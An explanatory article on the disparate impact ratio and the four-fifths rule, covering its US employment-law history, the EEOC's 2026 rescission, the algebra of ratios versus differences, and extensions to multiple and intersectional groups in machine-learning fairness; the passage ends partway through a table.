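# The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule, from two groups to several and from test to training objective

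## What does the disparate impact ratio measure?

The disparate impact ratio compares how often two groups of people receive a favourable decision, such as a job offer, a loan or a licence. It is the lower of the two groups' rates divided by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio of 0.5 means that people in one group get the decision half as often as people in the other.

The ratio grew out of American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that polices discrimination at work, and other agencies adopted a warning threshold known as the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group (EEOC, 2024). In December 2026 the EEOC approved the withdrawal of the guidelines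 that contain the rule, according to a trade-association report, SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). By then the ratio had spread well beyond the agency, and machine-learning researchers use it, often with the same 0.8 threshold, to check the decisions of models.

### Groups, rates and the ratio

A protected group consists of people who share a trait that anti-discrimination law covers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while separate laws cover age and disability. EEOC (2025) noted in guidance on hiring software that many employers routinely check their ordinary hiring procedures for large negative effects on the Title VII groups.

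Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had hired people based on intelligence-test scores and high-school diplomas, which largely correlated with race, and the Court ruled against it even though the criteria did not mention race. Disparate impact is not illegal in itself, since an employer can defend the rule as a business necessity.

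The selection rate, written p, is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. The invented figures below describe one employer and four groups of applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| B | 150 | 60 | 0.40 |
| C | 100 | 32 | 0.32 |
| D | 50 | 13 | 0.26 |

For two groups with rates p₁ and p₂, the disparate impact ratio is

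min(p₁, p₂) / max(p₁, p₂).

For C against A, the ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. That is below 0.8, so under the four-fifths rule the gap would generally count as evidence of adverse impact against C. The employer would have had to select 40 people from group C instead of 32 to reach the threshold. The ratio for B against A is exactly 0.80, which is not below four-fifths. The agencies treated a ratio of exactly 80% this way in a worked example in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers. Feldman and colleagues use "less than or equal" in their opening definition, under which B would fail too.

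Writers also differ on which group's rate to use as the numerator. Feldman and colleagues always divide the minority's rate by the majority's, so their ratio is above 1 when the minority has the higher rate. If the lower rate is always the numerator, the ratio stays between 0 and 1, but readers can't tell from it alone which group has the lower rate. If nobody in either group is selected, the ratio is 0/0, so a convention is needed, usually to treat the groups as equal.

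When the ratio between every two groups is 1, all groups have the same selection rate, a condition called demographic parity. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) calls it statistical parity and states it as independence, meaning that knowing a person's group does not help predict the decision. The ratio therefore measures only distance from parity. It does not account for qualifications, the employer's reasons or whether the decisions turned out well.

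### When a model makes the decision

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "select" and "reject". Most classifiers first compute a numerical score, such as the estimated probability that an applicant will do well in the job, and then select applicants whose score is above a cut-off. The training loss is the number that training tries to reduce, typically a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each adjustable number in the model changes, and training uses it to adjust those numbers in small steps that lower the loss.

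Besse and colleagues compute the ratio twice, once for the decisions recorded in the training data and once for the classifier's output. If the second ratio is lower, the classifier has widened the gap in the data it learned from.

The ratio depends on both the scores and the cut-off. Suppose that the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that one group's average is half a standard deviation below the other's. With the cut-off at the higher group's average, the selection rates are 50% for that group and 31% for the other, a ratio of 0.62. If the cut-off is two standard deviations higher, the rates drop to 2.3% and 0.6%, a ratio of 0.27. If it is one standard deviation below the higher group's average, the rates are 84% and 69%, and the ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule even though nobody's score has changed. An employer with many vacancies will therefore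 tend to look better on this measure than an employer with few, even if both use the same test on the same applicants.

### Ratio against difference

The obvious alternative is to subtract. A and C differ by 18 percentage points. The two measures are tied together by a simple identity:

1 − ratio = difference / higher rate.

One minus the ratio is the difference between the two groups' rates divided by the higher rate, so a given difference lowers the ratio more when rates are low. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5. The four-fifths rule tolerates a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate, which is ten points if the higher rate is 50% and 0.4 points if it is 2%.

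A result from Feldman and colleagues relates the difference in selection rates to how well an observer could guess each person's group from the decisions alone. Suppose the observer guesses "A" for everyone selected and "C" for everyone rejected. The guess is wrong for the 50% of A who were rejected and the 32% of C who were selected, an average error of 41%, compared with 50% for coin-tossing. In general the average error is (1 − difference) / 2, so a larger difference makes group membership easier to guess. With selection rates of 2% and 1%, the error is 49.5%, so the decisions are almost no help in guessing. Yet a member of one group is still twice as likely to be selected, which is probably what matters to an applicant.

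In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) studied how often the two measures disagree in practice, partly because other researchers seemed not to be asking. They spoke to five research teams that had used one of the measures in training, and all five had chosen the difference because earlier work had used it.

Yeh and colleagues proved that 1 − ratio is never smaller than the difference. A ratio of at least 0.8 therefore guarantees a difference of at most 0.2, but a tiny difference guarantees nothing about the ratio. This is partly because a tolerance of 0.2 means something different on each scale. The more informative result is that the two measures can differ widely when at least one rate can get close to zero. If the rates can fall anywhere between 0.01 and 0.41, a ten-point difference is compatible with any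 ratio from 0.09 to 0.76. If they stay between 0.26 and 0.50, as in the invented table, the same difference limits the ratio to between 0.72 and 0.80.

Their experiments fit this. They compared Black and white defendants in COMPAS, a dataset that records whether defendants went on to commit crimes, and Democrats and Republicans in LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled true or false. For each setting they drew the parameters of a simple classifier at random 1.5 million times and plotted the difference against the ratio. For accuracy, which stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, the plot was almost a straight line. False positive rates (the share of true negatives that a model wrongly labels positive) and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and for these the same difference could occur with very different ratios.

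They then removed race or party, and close proxies for them, from the inputs. The differences shrank, but the ratios still ranged over the whole scale. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference without any adjustment, and readers may learn very little from a developer who reports only the difference.

When Yeh and colleagues added either the ratio or the difference to the training loss as a penalty, the resulting models fell on nearly the same line, because the ratio penalty is the difference penalty with a different weight. They also tried an algorithm that guarantees, with high confidence, that the trained model stays within a stated limit. For false negative rates on COMPAS, models held to a limit on the difference had widely scattered ratios, while models held to a limit on the ratio stayed on a line.

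They advise using the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to, and ideally reporting both. The advice seems sound for error rates, which get closer to zero as models improve. It is less secure for hiring, because their experiments compared only two groups at a time and measured error rates and accuracy rather than selection rates. The algebra holds for any pair of rates, but selection rates can take any value, including those close to 1.

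### Selection against rejection

When selection rates are close to 1, the disparate impact ratio can change greatly depending on whether one counts selections or rejections. Suppose an employer selects 95% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of selection rates is about 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the employer rejects 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.5. The difference between the groups' rates is five percentage points in both cases.

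| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.32 (A and C) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.96 and 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The two ratios agree only when the groups' selection rates are equal or add up to exactly 1. If unequal rates add up to less than 1, selection is the rarer outcome when the two rates are averaged, and counting selections gives the lower ratio. If they add up to more than 1, rejection is rarer, and counting rejections gives the lower ratio.

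Yeh and colleagues advise preferring the ratio, but that settles little until someone decides which outcome to count. In their opening example, a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as future criminals, a ratio of 0.5 that they rightly find alarming. If we instead count the defendants whom the model correctly cleared, the rates are 98% and 99%, and the ratio is 0.99. The argument for counting false alarms is that they are what harms people.

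The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so it can miss large differences in rejection rates. If every group has a selection rate of at least 80%, no ratio can fall below 0.8, even if all the rejected applicants come from one group. This is most likely to happen in screening steps that reject few people, such as background checks.

The agencies knew about it. The 0.96 and 0.90 in the last row of the table come from an example in the EEOC's questions and answers, in which an employer turns away anyone with an arrest record. The rule would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is about 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still have found adverse impact, because the percentages were nationwide figures from a sample large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, and Hispanic applicants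 were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

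## Where did the four-fifths threshold come from, and does it still stand?

The agencies could find adverse impact at a ratio of 0.94 because the four-fifths rule was never law, and Title VII contains no number. A committee in California settled on 80% as a compromise in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted the figure later that decade to help them decide which employers to look at. The EEOC has now voted to drop the rule, but employers still face liability for disparate impact because that liability comes from the statute. Only Congress can change the statute, though a court could strike it down.

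### From Griggs to the Uniform Guidelines

*Griggs v. Duke Power* began at a power station in North Carolina. Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, Duke Power hired Black workers only into its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day the law took effect, the company began requiring new employees to have a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests to work anywhere else in the plant.

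The Supreme Court had two sets of figures. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, a disparate impact ratio of 0.35. In an earlier EEOC case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, a ratio of 0.10. These gaps were so wide that the justices did not need to decide how small a gap would be acceptable. In March 1971 they held unanimously that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the employer must show how such a practice relates to the job. Duke Power could not show this, and white employees who had never met the new requirements were doing the work well.

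The decision left enforcement agencies with the practical problem of choosing which employers to pursue. In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a committee of 32 testing specialists, and the state guidelines of October 1972 contained the 80% threshold. According to *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), by the employment-testing consultant Dan Biddle, some members wanted 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. Members also wanted a test of statistical significance, which estimates how easily chance could produce a gap. They doubted that the commission's field staff could run one, whereas anyone could divide two percentages. Biddle's account doesn't link 80% to a measured harm, or to any evidence that a ratio of 0.79 is much worse than 0.81.

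The EEOC's 1970 testing guidelines set no numerical threshold. In 1976 the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted different guidelines that included the four-fifths rule, while the EEOC kept its own. Employers therefore faced two federal standards until August 1978, when all four agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

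Congress never gave the EEOC the power to make binding rules about what counts as discrimination under Title VII. The Guidelines were the agencies' interpretation of the law. Judges often gave them weight but did not have to follow them.

### What section 4(D) provides

Section 4(D) of the Guidelines contains the four-fifths rule. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the race, sex or ethnic group with the highest rate, which is not always white applicants or men. In the invented table, group A has the highest rate and D has the lowest ratio, 0.52. Employers had to check for adverse impact once a year, and only for groups that made up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce, which excluded most very small groups.

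The word "generally" applies in both directions. A rate above four-fifths of the highest will generally not count as evidence of adverse impact, and the section lists exceptions on both sides of the threshold.

A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. In their questions and answers, the agencies gave the example of an employer that hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, for rates of 15% and 10% and a ratio of 0.67. If one of those jobs had gone to a woman instead of a man, women would have had the higher rate, 20% against 10%. The agencies would not have asked this employer to justify its procedure without more evidence, such as figures over a longer period.

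A low ratio may also be excused if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual, since the rule would otherwise penalize employers for advertising widely. Suppose an employer hires 20% of its male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. A campaign then brings in another 100 women, many with less experience, and the employer hires 10 of them. The employer has hired more women, but their selection rate has fallen to 15% and the ratio from 1 to 0.75.

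A selection process with a ratio above 0.8 can still have adverse impact if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", as with the employer who turned away people with arrest records, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. People who never apply are missing from the denominator of their group's selection rate, so their absence does not lower the rate and may raise it.

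If an employer had not kept the required data and employed noticeably fewer members of a group than expected from the local labour market, the agencies could infer adverse impact from the missing records.

In the questions and answers, the agencies called the threshold a rule of thumb and wrote that it was "not intended as a legal definition". They also wrote that the rule did not tolerate up to 20% discrimination, but only gave them a basis for drawing a first inference and asking for more information.

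### How a case runs

Suppose an applicant from group C sues the employer over a written test. She has to identify the test as the cause of the gap and support this with statistics. If she succeeds, the employer must demonstrate that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", for instance with a study showing that people who scored higher also did the job better. Even if the employer does, she can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose, such as another test that predicts performance as well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

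The Supreme Court laid out this order of proof in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) and weakened it in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). After *Wards Cove*, an employer only had to produce some evidence of a legitimate business reason, and the worker had to persuade the court that the reason did not hold up. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of persuasion back on the employer and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. Workers must still identify a particular practice, except where the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. An applicant who challenges a model that blends dozens of inputs into one score would probably rely on that exception.

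A worker who wins a disparate impact case can get back pay and a court order against the practice. Congress reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

The 1991 Act sets no threshold for the size of the gap, and judges have treated the four-fifths rule only as a rule of thumb, as four justices noted in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Even a ratio far above four-fifths may not protect an employer. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the city's police department had tested officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years, more than 98% of Black officers and cadets passed, against more than 99% of white ones, a ratio of about 0.99. The federal appeals court still found that the officers had made the statistical showing of disparate impact, because the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance.

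### One stage or the whole process

Most employers select in stages, and the ratio can differ at each. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned state employees who had to pass a written test to be considered for permanent posts as supervisors. Of 48 Black candidates 26 passed (54%), and of 259 white candidates 206 passed (80%), a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates, or 23% and 14% of the original candidates in each group. Over the whole process the ratio was 0.59, and white candidates had the lower rate.

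Connecticut argued that this final result, the "bottom line", answered the complaint. The Guidelines gave the argument some support, since the agencies had stated in section 4(C) that they would not usually act against one component if the whole process showed no adverse impact. The Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's opportunities, and that a Black candidate who failed an unjustified test gains nothing when the employer promotes another Black candidate. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact claims concern groups, so the group's overall result should settle them. He also warned that some public employers might turn to quotas.

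Powell had a point about consistency, since the statistics that open such a case describe only groups. But the majority's reading has a practical advantage, which the invented figures can show. B's overall ratio against A is exactly 0.80, so B passes. Suppose that the employer reached those totals in two stages:

| Stage | A | B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the written test | 160 of 200 (0.80) | 84 of 150 (0.56) | 0.70 |
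| Get the job after passing | 100 of 160 (0.63) | 60 of 84 (0.71) | 1.14 |
| Whole process | 100 of 200 (0.50) | 60 of 150 (0.40) | 0.80 |

The stage ratios multiply to give the overall ratio, so a high ratio at the second stage can offset a low one at the first. Under *Teal*, the members of B who failed the test can still challenge it. Employers who check each stage separately can also miss a low overall ratio. Three stages with a ratio of 0.9 each would all pass the four-fifths rule, but the whole process would have a ratio of 0.73 and fail.

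### The withdrawal of 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and told the Attorney General and the chair of the EEOC to review pending cases that relied on it. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on an internal EEOC memo instructing staff to close, by the end of the month, charges based only on disparate impact. Workers with such charges could still sue on their own. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

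On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department sent the EEOC an opinion finding the agency's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional, according to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*. *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional* (Appel, 2026) reported the same conclusion. The opinion came from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Agencies by custom treat its opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them.

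In its July agenda, the EEOC listed ten planned rule changes, including rescinding the Guidelines. The law firm Ogletree pointed out that such an agenda states an agency's intentions and does not change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. On 9 December SHRM reported that the EEOC had approved a final rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2–1 vote on 8 December. The July agenda had projected that the rule would take effect in January 2027.

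The EEOC's final rule covers the interpretive parts, including the four-fifths rule and the standards for showing that a test is valid. A separate proposal covers the duty to keep records about selection procedures, as the National Law Review explained in its account of the agenda. The two are separate because an agency can withdraw its own interpretation without first asking for public comment, but Congress gave the EEOC real rule-making power over record-keeping, so changes there need a fuller procedure.

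The EEOC also wrote in its summary of the plan that rescission "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of the Guidelines. The Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, each have their own regulations that contain or refer to the text, and the EEOC cannot repeal those. These regulations probably have little effect now. The Justice Department is unlikely to enforce guidelines that its own lawyers consider unconstitutional, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the order under which the Labor Department had applied its copy to federal contractors.

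| Source of the rule | Who can change it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact liability in Title VII | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | In force |
| *Griggs*, *Teal* and other precedents | The Supreme Court, or Congress by statute | In force |
| The four-fifths rule in the EEOC's Guidelines | The EEOC | EEOC approved rescission |
| Record-keeping duties in the EEOC's Guidelines | The EEOC, after public comment | Separate proposal to rescind |
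| Other agencies' versions of the Guidelines | Each agency | Outside the EEOC's rule |
| State and city rules | States and cities | Outside the EEOC's rule |

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an "impact ratio" for each group. The city took the calculation from section 4(D) but set no minimum ratio.

Two other EEOC decisions in the same week make disparities harder to find or challenge. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting annual figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers by job category. The commission also stopped hearing class-action claims from federal employees, who must now take them to federal court.

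Investigators used the workforce reports to decide where to look, but they could not calculate a disparate impact ratio from them because the reports counted employees, not applicants. The record-keeping duties in the Guidelines matter more for the ratio, since nobody can calculate it without counts of applicants and selections by group. The pending proposal on records may therefore affect future cases more than the loss of the 0.8 threshold does.

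### The arguments over rescission

The main argument for rescission is constitutional. An employer who knows that a ratio of 0.64 could trigger an investigation has a reason to select eight more people from group C because of their group, which is intentional discrimination against everyone else. Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument in a separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), writing that disparate impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales". Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, makes a similar argument about workforce data. She told NPR that some companies had used their figures to favour certain groups in hiring and promotion, at the expense of white people and men.

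The Guidelines have also drawn technical criticism, which began before the present administration. In *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011), the psychologists Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks argued that the validation standards had fallen behind the research. They wrote that evidence that a test works for one job often carries over to similar jobs elsewhere, yet the Guidelines pushed employers to prove it again. The law firm Seyfarth reported that the EEOC also cited outdated rules and guidance when it announced its ten initiatives.

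Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, opposed ending the data collection. According to Seyfarth, she argued in July that disparate impact analyses, validation studies, EEOC investigations, employers' checks on themselves and new state laws all need demographic data. Lucas answered by citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the Guidelines. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that enforcement would become slower and more laborious without the annual reports. Kotagal and Gilbride were defending the workforce reports, but their argument is stronger for records of who applied and who was hired.

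Employers also lose the assurance in the Guidelines that a ratio above 0.8 would usually keep the agencies away. Courts have never offered that assurance. Suppose a large company selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.96, which an agency would normally have ignored, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times. A court that looks at statistical significance might let the case proceed. A company that hires in large numbers could therefore face a stricter test in private lawsuits than it used to face from the government.

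The EEOC cannot fully answer the constitutional argument by dropping the threshold. If the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers towards quotas, that threat comes mainly from Title VII and will last as long as applicants can sue. Dropping the threshold may even strengthen the threat for cautious employers, who no longer have an official figure at which they can stop worrying. The technical complaint is sound, but it is mostly about how employers validate tests, and the agencies could have addressed it by rewriting the sections on validation.

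### The case before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has not taken up the constitutional question directly. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a dispute about admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). A group of parents claims that the district designed its race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino children and fewer Asian American ones. The parents allege intentional discrimination, and their claim does not involve Title VII. The justices will decide whether a group that claims to be the target of a neutral policy must also show that the policy harmed it disproportionately.

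The parents lost in the lower courts because Asian American students still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. This benchmark is closely related to the disparate impact ratio, since a group's share of admissions divided by its share of applications equals its selection rate divided by the overall selection rate. In the invented table, group A makes up 40% of applicants and 49% of those selected, because its rate of 0.50 is above the overall rate of 0.41. If a new policy had cut A's rate from 0.70 to 0.50, A would still pass both the benchmark and the four-fifths rule, because it has the highest rate of any group. The parents' lawyers argue that a government could therefore "set specific racial targets, hit them" and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The school system replies that its policy is a colour-blind lottery.

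Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect how disparate impact operates in employment. The effect may be limited. A win for the parents would make it easier to prove intentional discrimination without a statistical disparity. The Court could rule that way without deciding whether Congress may make employers liable for unintended disparities.

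## How is a two-group ratio extended to several groups?

With more than two groups, the ratio depends on which comparison we make. In the Montgomery County case, the lower courts compared Asian American children with all applicants together, while the Uniform Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. The four groups in the invented table form six pairs and can also be merged in several ways.

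Feldman and colleagues defined disparate impact only for two classes. For a trait with more values, such as ethnicity, they named one group the "default" and compared every other group with it. They acknowledged that this ignores how one group's gain may be another's loss. They left a general treatment aside because, they said, legal thought on discrimination is binary. The four-fifths rule is only partly binary, as it has covered several groups since 1978 but compares them two at a time.

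### The lowest rate over the highest

The all-pairs ratio is the smallest disparate impact ratio among all pairs of groups. In the invented table, the six pairs have ratios of 0.80 (A and B), 0.64 (A and C), 0.52 (A and D), 0.80 (B and C), 0.65 (B and D) and 0.81 (C and D), so the all-pairs ratio is 0.52.

Nobody needs to compute all six, because the all-pairs ratio always equals the lowest rate divided by the highest. Take any two groups. The lower of their rates is at least the lowest rate of all, and the higher of their rates is at most the highest rate of all. Their ratio therefore can't be smaller than

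lowest rate / highest rate.

The groups with the lowest and highest rates are one of the pairs, and their ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest. The proof needs only that at least one group has a rate above zero.

With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 91 for 14 groups, but the smallest ratio is always the lowest rate divided by the highest, and one pass over the 14 rates finds both. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, point out the same shortcut for differences. The same two groups have the largest difference, which is 0.24 in the table.

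The Guidelines divide by the highest rate because if any pair of groups has a ratio below 0.8, the group with the lowest rate will also fail against the group with the highest. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the agencies' example with four groups. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The all-pairs ratio is 0.75.

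A single ratio doesn't show how many groups are behind. If the employer in the invented table selected eight more people from C, C would pass the four-fifths rule, but the all-pairs ratio would stay at 0.52 because of D.

Researchers now usually also take the worst pair, but they use the difference between its rates instead of the ratio. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, describe the largest absolute difference across all groups as the common approach, and their software computes it. They mention disparate impact only as one of several other strategies. To convert the largest difference into the all-pairs ratio, a reader also needs the highest rate. Grazioso and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine data for bias but does not specify how to measure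 it, so the choice falls largely to providers and standard-setters.

### Other denominators

Besides the highest rate, the denominator can be the overall rate of all applicants (0.41 in the table), the rate of everyone outside the group, or the rate of a fixed reference group. The last column shows how many more people the employer would have to select from C, with all other selections unchanged, for C's ratio to reach 0.80.

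| Each group's rate divided by | A | B | C | D | Extra selections from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest rate | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 8 |
| The overall rate | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1 |
| The rate of everyone else | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 3 |
| The rate of B, as a fixed reference | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 |

D fails by a wide margin whatever the denominator. C fails badly against the highest rate and narrowly against the overall rate, but passes against B's rate. Dividing by the highest rate always gives the lowest ratio, because neither an average nor a single group's rate can exceed the highest rate.

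Comparing a disadvantaged group's selection rate with the overall rate understates the disparity, and more so the larger the group, because the group's own members count toward the overall rate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group with a selection rate of 0.26 and the other 100 to a group with a rate of 0.50. The overall rate is 0.284, so the larger group's ratio to it is 0.92, although its members are about half as likely to be selected as the other applicants.

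Comparing the group with everyone else removes this problem and gives 0.52. But the selection rate for everyone else depends on the sizes of the other groups. If C had 1,000 applicants instead of 100, D's ratio against everyone else would rise from 0.61 to 0.73, even if every group's selection rate stayed the same.

Theorists like to compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate because it makes the algebra simpler. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, call this ratio the "mean ratio" and derive the most accurate classifier under a limit on it. They apply the limit to rejections as well as selections, which also caps how far any group's selection rate can rise above the average. With a limit of 0.8 and an overall rate of 0.41, every group's selection rate must lie between 0.328 and 0.528. Two groups at the ends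 of that range have a ratio of 0.62, so a model can satisfy the limit and still fail the four-fifths rule.

A fixed reference group is easy to explain, and the denominator does not jump from year to year when a tiny group happens to have the highest rate. But someone has to choose the reference, and the choice can be wrong. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, white candidates had the lower promotion rate over the whole process. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives 1.70, which a test that looks only for ratios below 0.8 would not flag. A fixed reference also leaves out gaps between the other groups. If one group's rate is four-fifths of the reference rate and another's is five-fourths of it, both are within the tolerance, but their ratio to each other is 0.64. The neighbour ratio, which compares only adjacent groups in an ordering, also leaves out most pairs.

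### Averages over pairs

The computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė set out the main options for several groups: compare every pair, compare each group with the rest, or compare all groups with the disadvantaged one. In *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, Duong and Conrad (2024) express these options as formulas, again using differences. They compare every pair to avoid deciding in advance which group is disadvantaged, then take the sum, average or maximum of the differences.

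The average of the six ratios in the invented table is 0.70. Unlike the all-pairs ratio, it improves to 0.74 when the employer selects eight more people from C. But an average over pairs can hide a badly treated group. If nine groups have equal rates and a tenth has half their rate, nine of the 45 pairs have a ratio of 0.5 and 36 have a ratio of 1, so the average is 0.90. Adding more groups with the same rate as the nine would raise the average without helping the tenth group.

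Duong and Conrad liken the sum to a utilitarian view, which adds up everyone's welfare, and the maximum to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Žliobaitė recommended the maximum after talking to legal experts. The maximum seems right for a legal warning sign, since equality among nine groups does not help members of a tenth that fares worse. An average is more useful for tracking an employer's progress across all groups.

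### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues, in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2020), turned the four-fifths rule into a sliding scale that they call differential fairness. A decision process is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every two groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the largest absolute logarithm of any such ratio, so equal rates give an ε of 0. In the invented table, the widest gap in selection rates is between A and D, and ln(0.50 / 0.26) = 0.65. The definition also covers rejections, where the same two groups give ln(0.74 / 0.50) = 0.39. ε is the larger of the two, 0.65.

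The four-fifths threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22, because −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Any process with an ε of at most 0.22 passes the four-fifths rule, but a process can also pass with a larger ε, because ε compares rejection rates as well as selection rates. The earlier employer with selection rates of 95% and 90% has an ε of ln 2 = 0.69, because it rejects one group twice as often as the other. Its ε is worse than that of the employer in the invented table, whose group D has half A's chance of a job. Differential fairness therefore detects gaps in rejection rates that the four-fifths rule misses, but it treats a doubled risk of a rare rejection as at least as serious as a halved chance of selection.

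The name comes from differential privacy, a method of limiting how much published data can reveal about any one person. Here ε limits how much a decision reveals about a person's group. Suppose an observer knows only that an applicant belongs to A or D. The odds of A are then 200 to 50, or 4 to 1. If the observer learns that the employer selected the applicant, the odds rise to 100 to 13, or 7.7 to 1. They have grown by a factor of 1.92, which is e^0.65, and no other decision or pair of groups in the table would shift them further. Even with selection rates of 2% and 1%, where most decisions are rejections that barely change the odds, each selection doubles the odds that the applicant belongs to the group with the higher rate.

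Foulds and colleagues also prove that ε limits differences in welfare. If people attach some value to each outcome, the average value two groups receive can differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

A group with no selections makes ε infinite, even if the group has only three members. Adding a small constant to each count when training models with the measure avoids this problem.

### Groups defined by several traits

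An intersectional group is one that people belong to because of two or more traits together, such as Black women. The number of groups is the product of the number of values each trait can take. Two sexes and seven race or ethnicity categories make 14 groups, and adding five age bands makes 70. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024. The usual method, which Grazioso and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both follow, treats every combination as a value of one new trait, so the all-pairs ratio works as before.

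A model can pass on each trait separately and fail on the combination. Duong and Conrad give an extreme case with four people. The old man and the young woman get the favourable outcome, and the old woman and the young man do not. Old people, young people, men and women each have a rate of 50%, so the ratio for each trait is 1, but the four combinations have rates of either 100% or 0%.

A less artificial case has 400 applicants:

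| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
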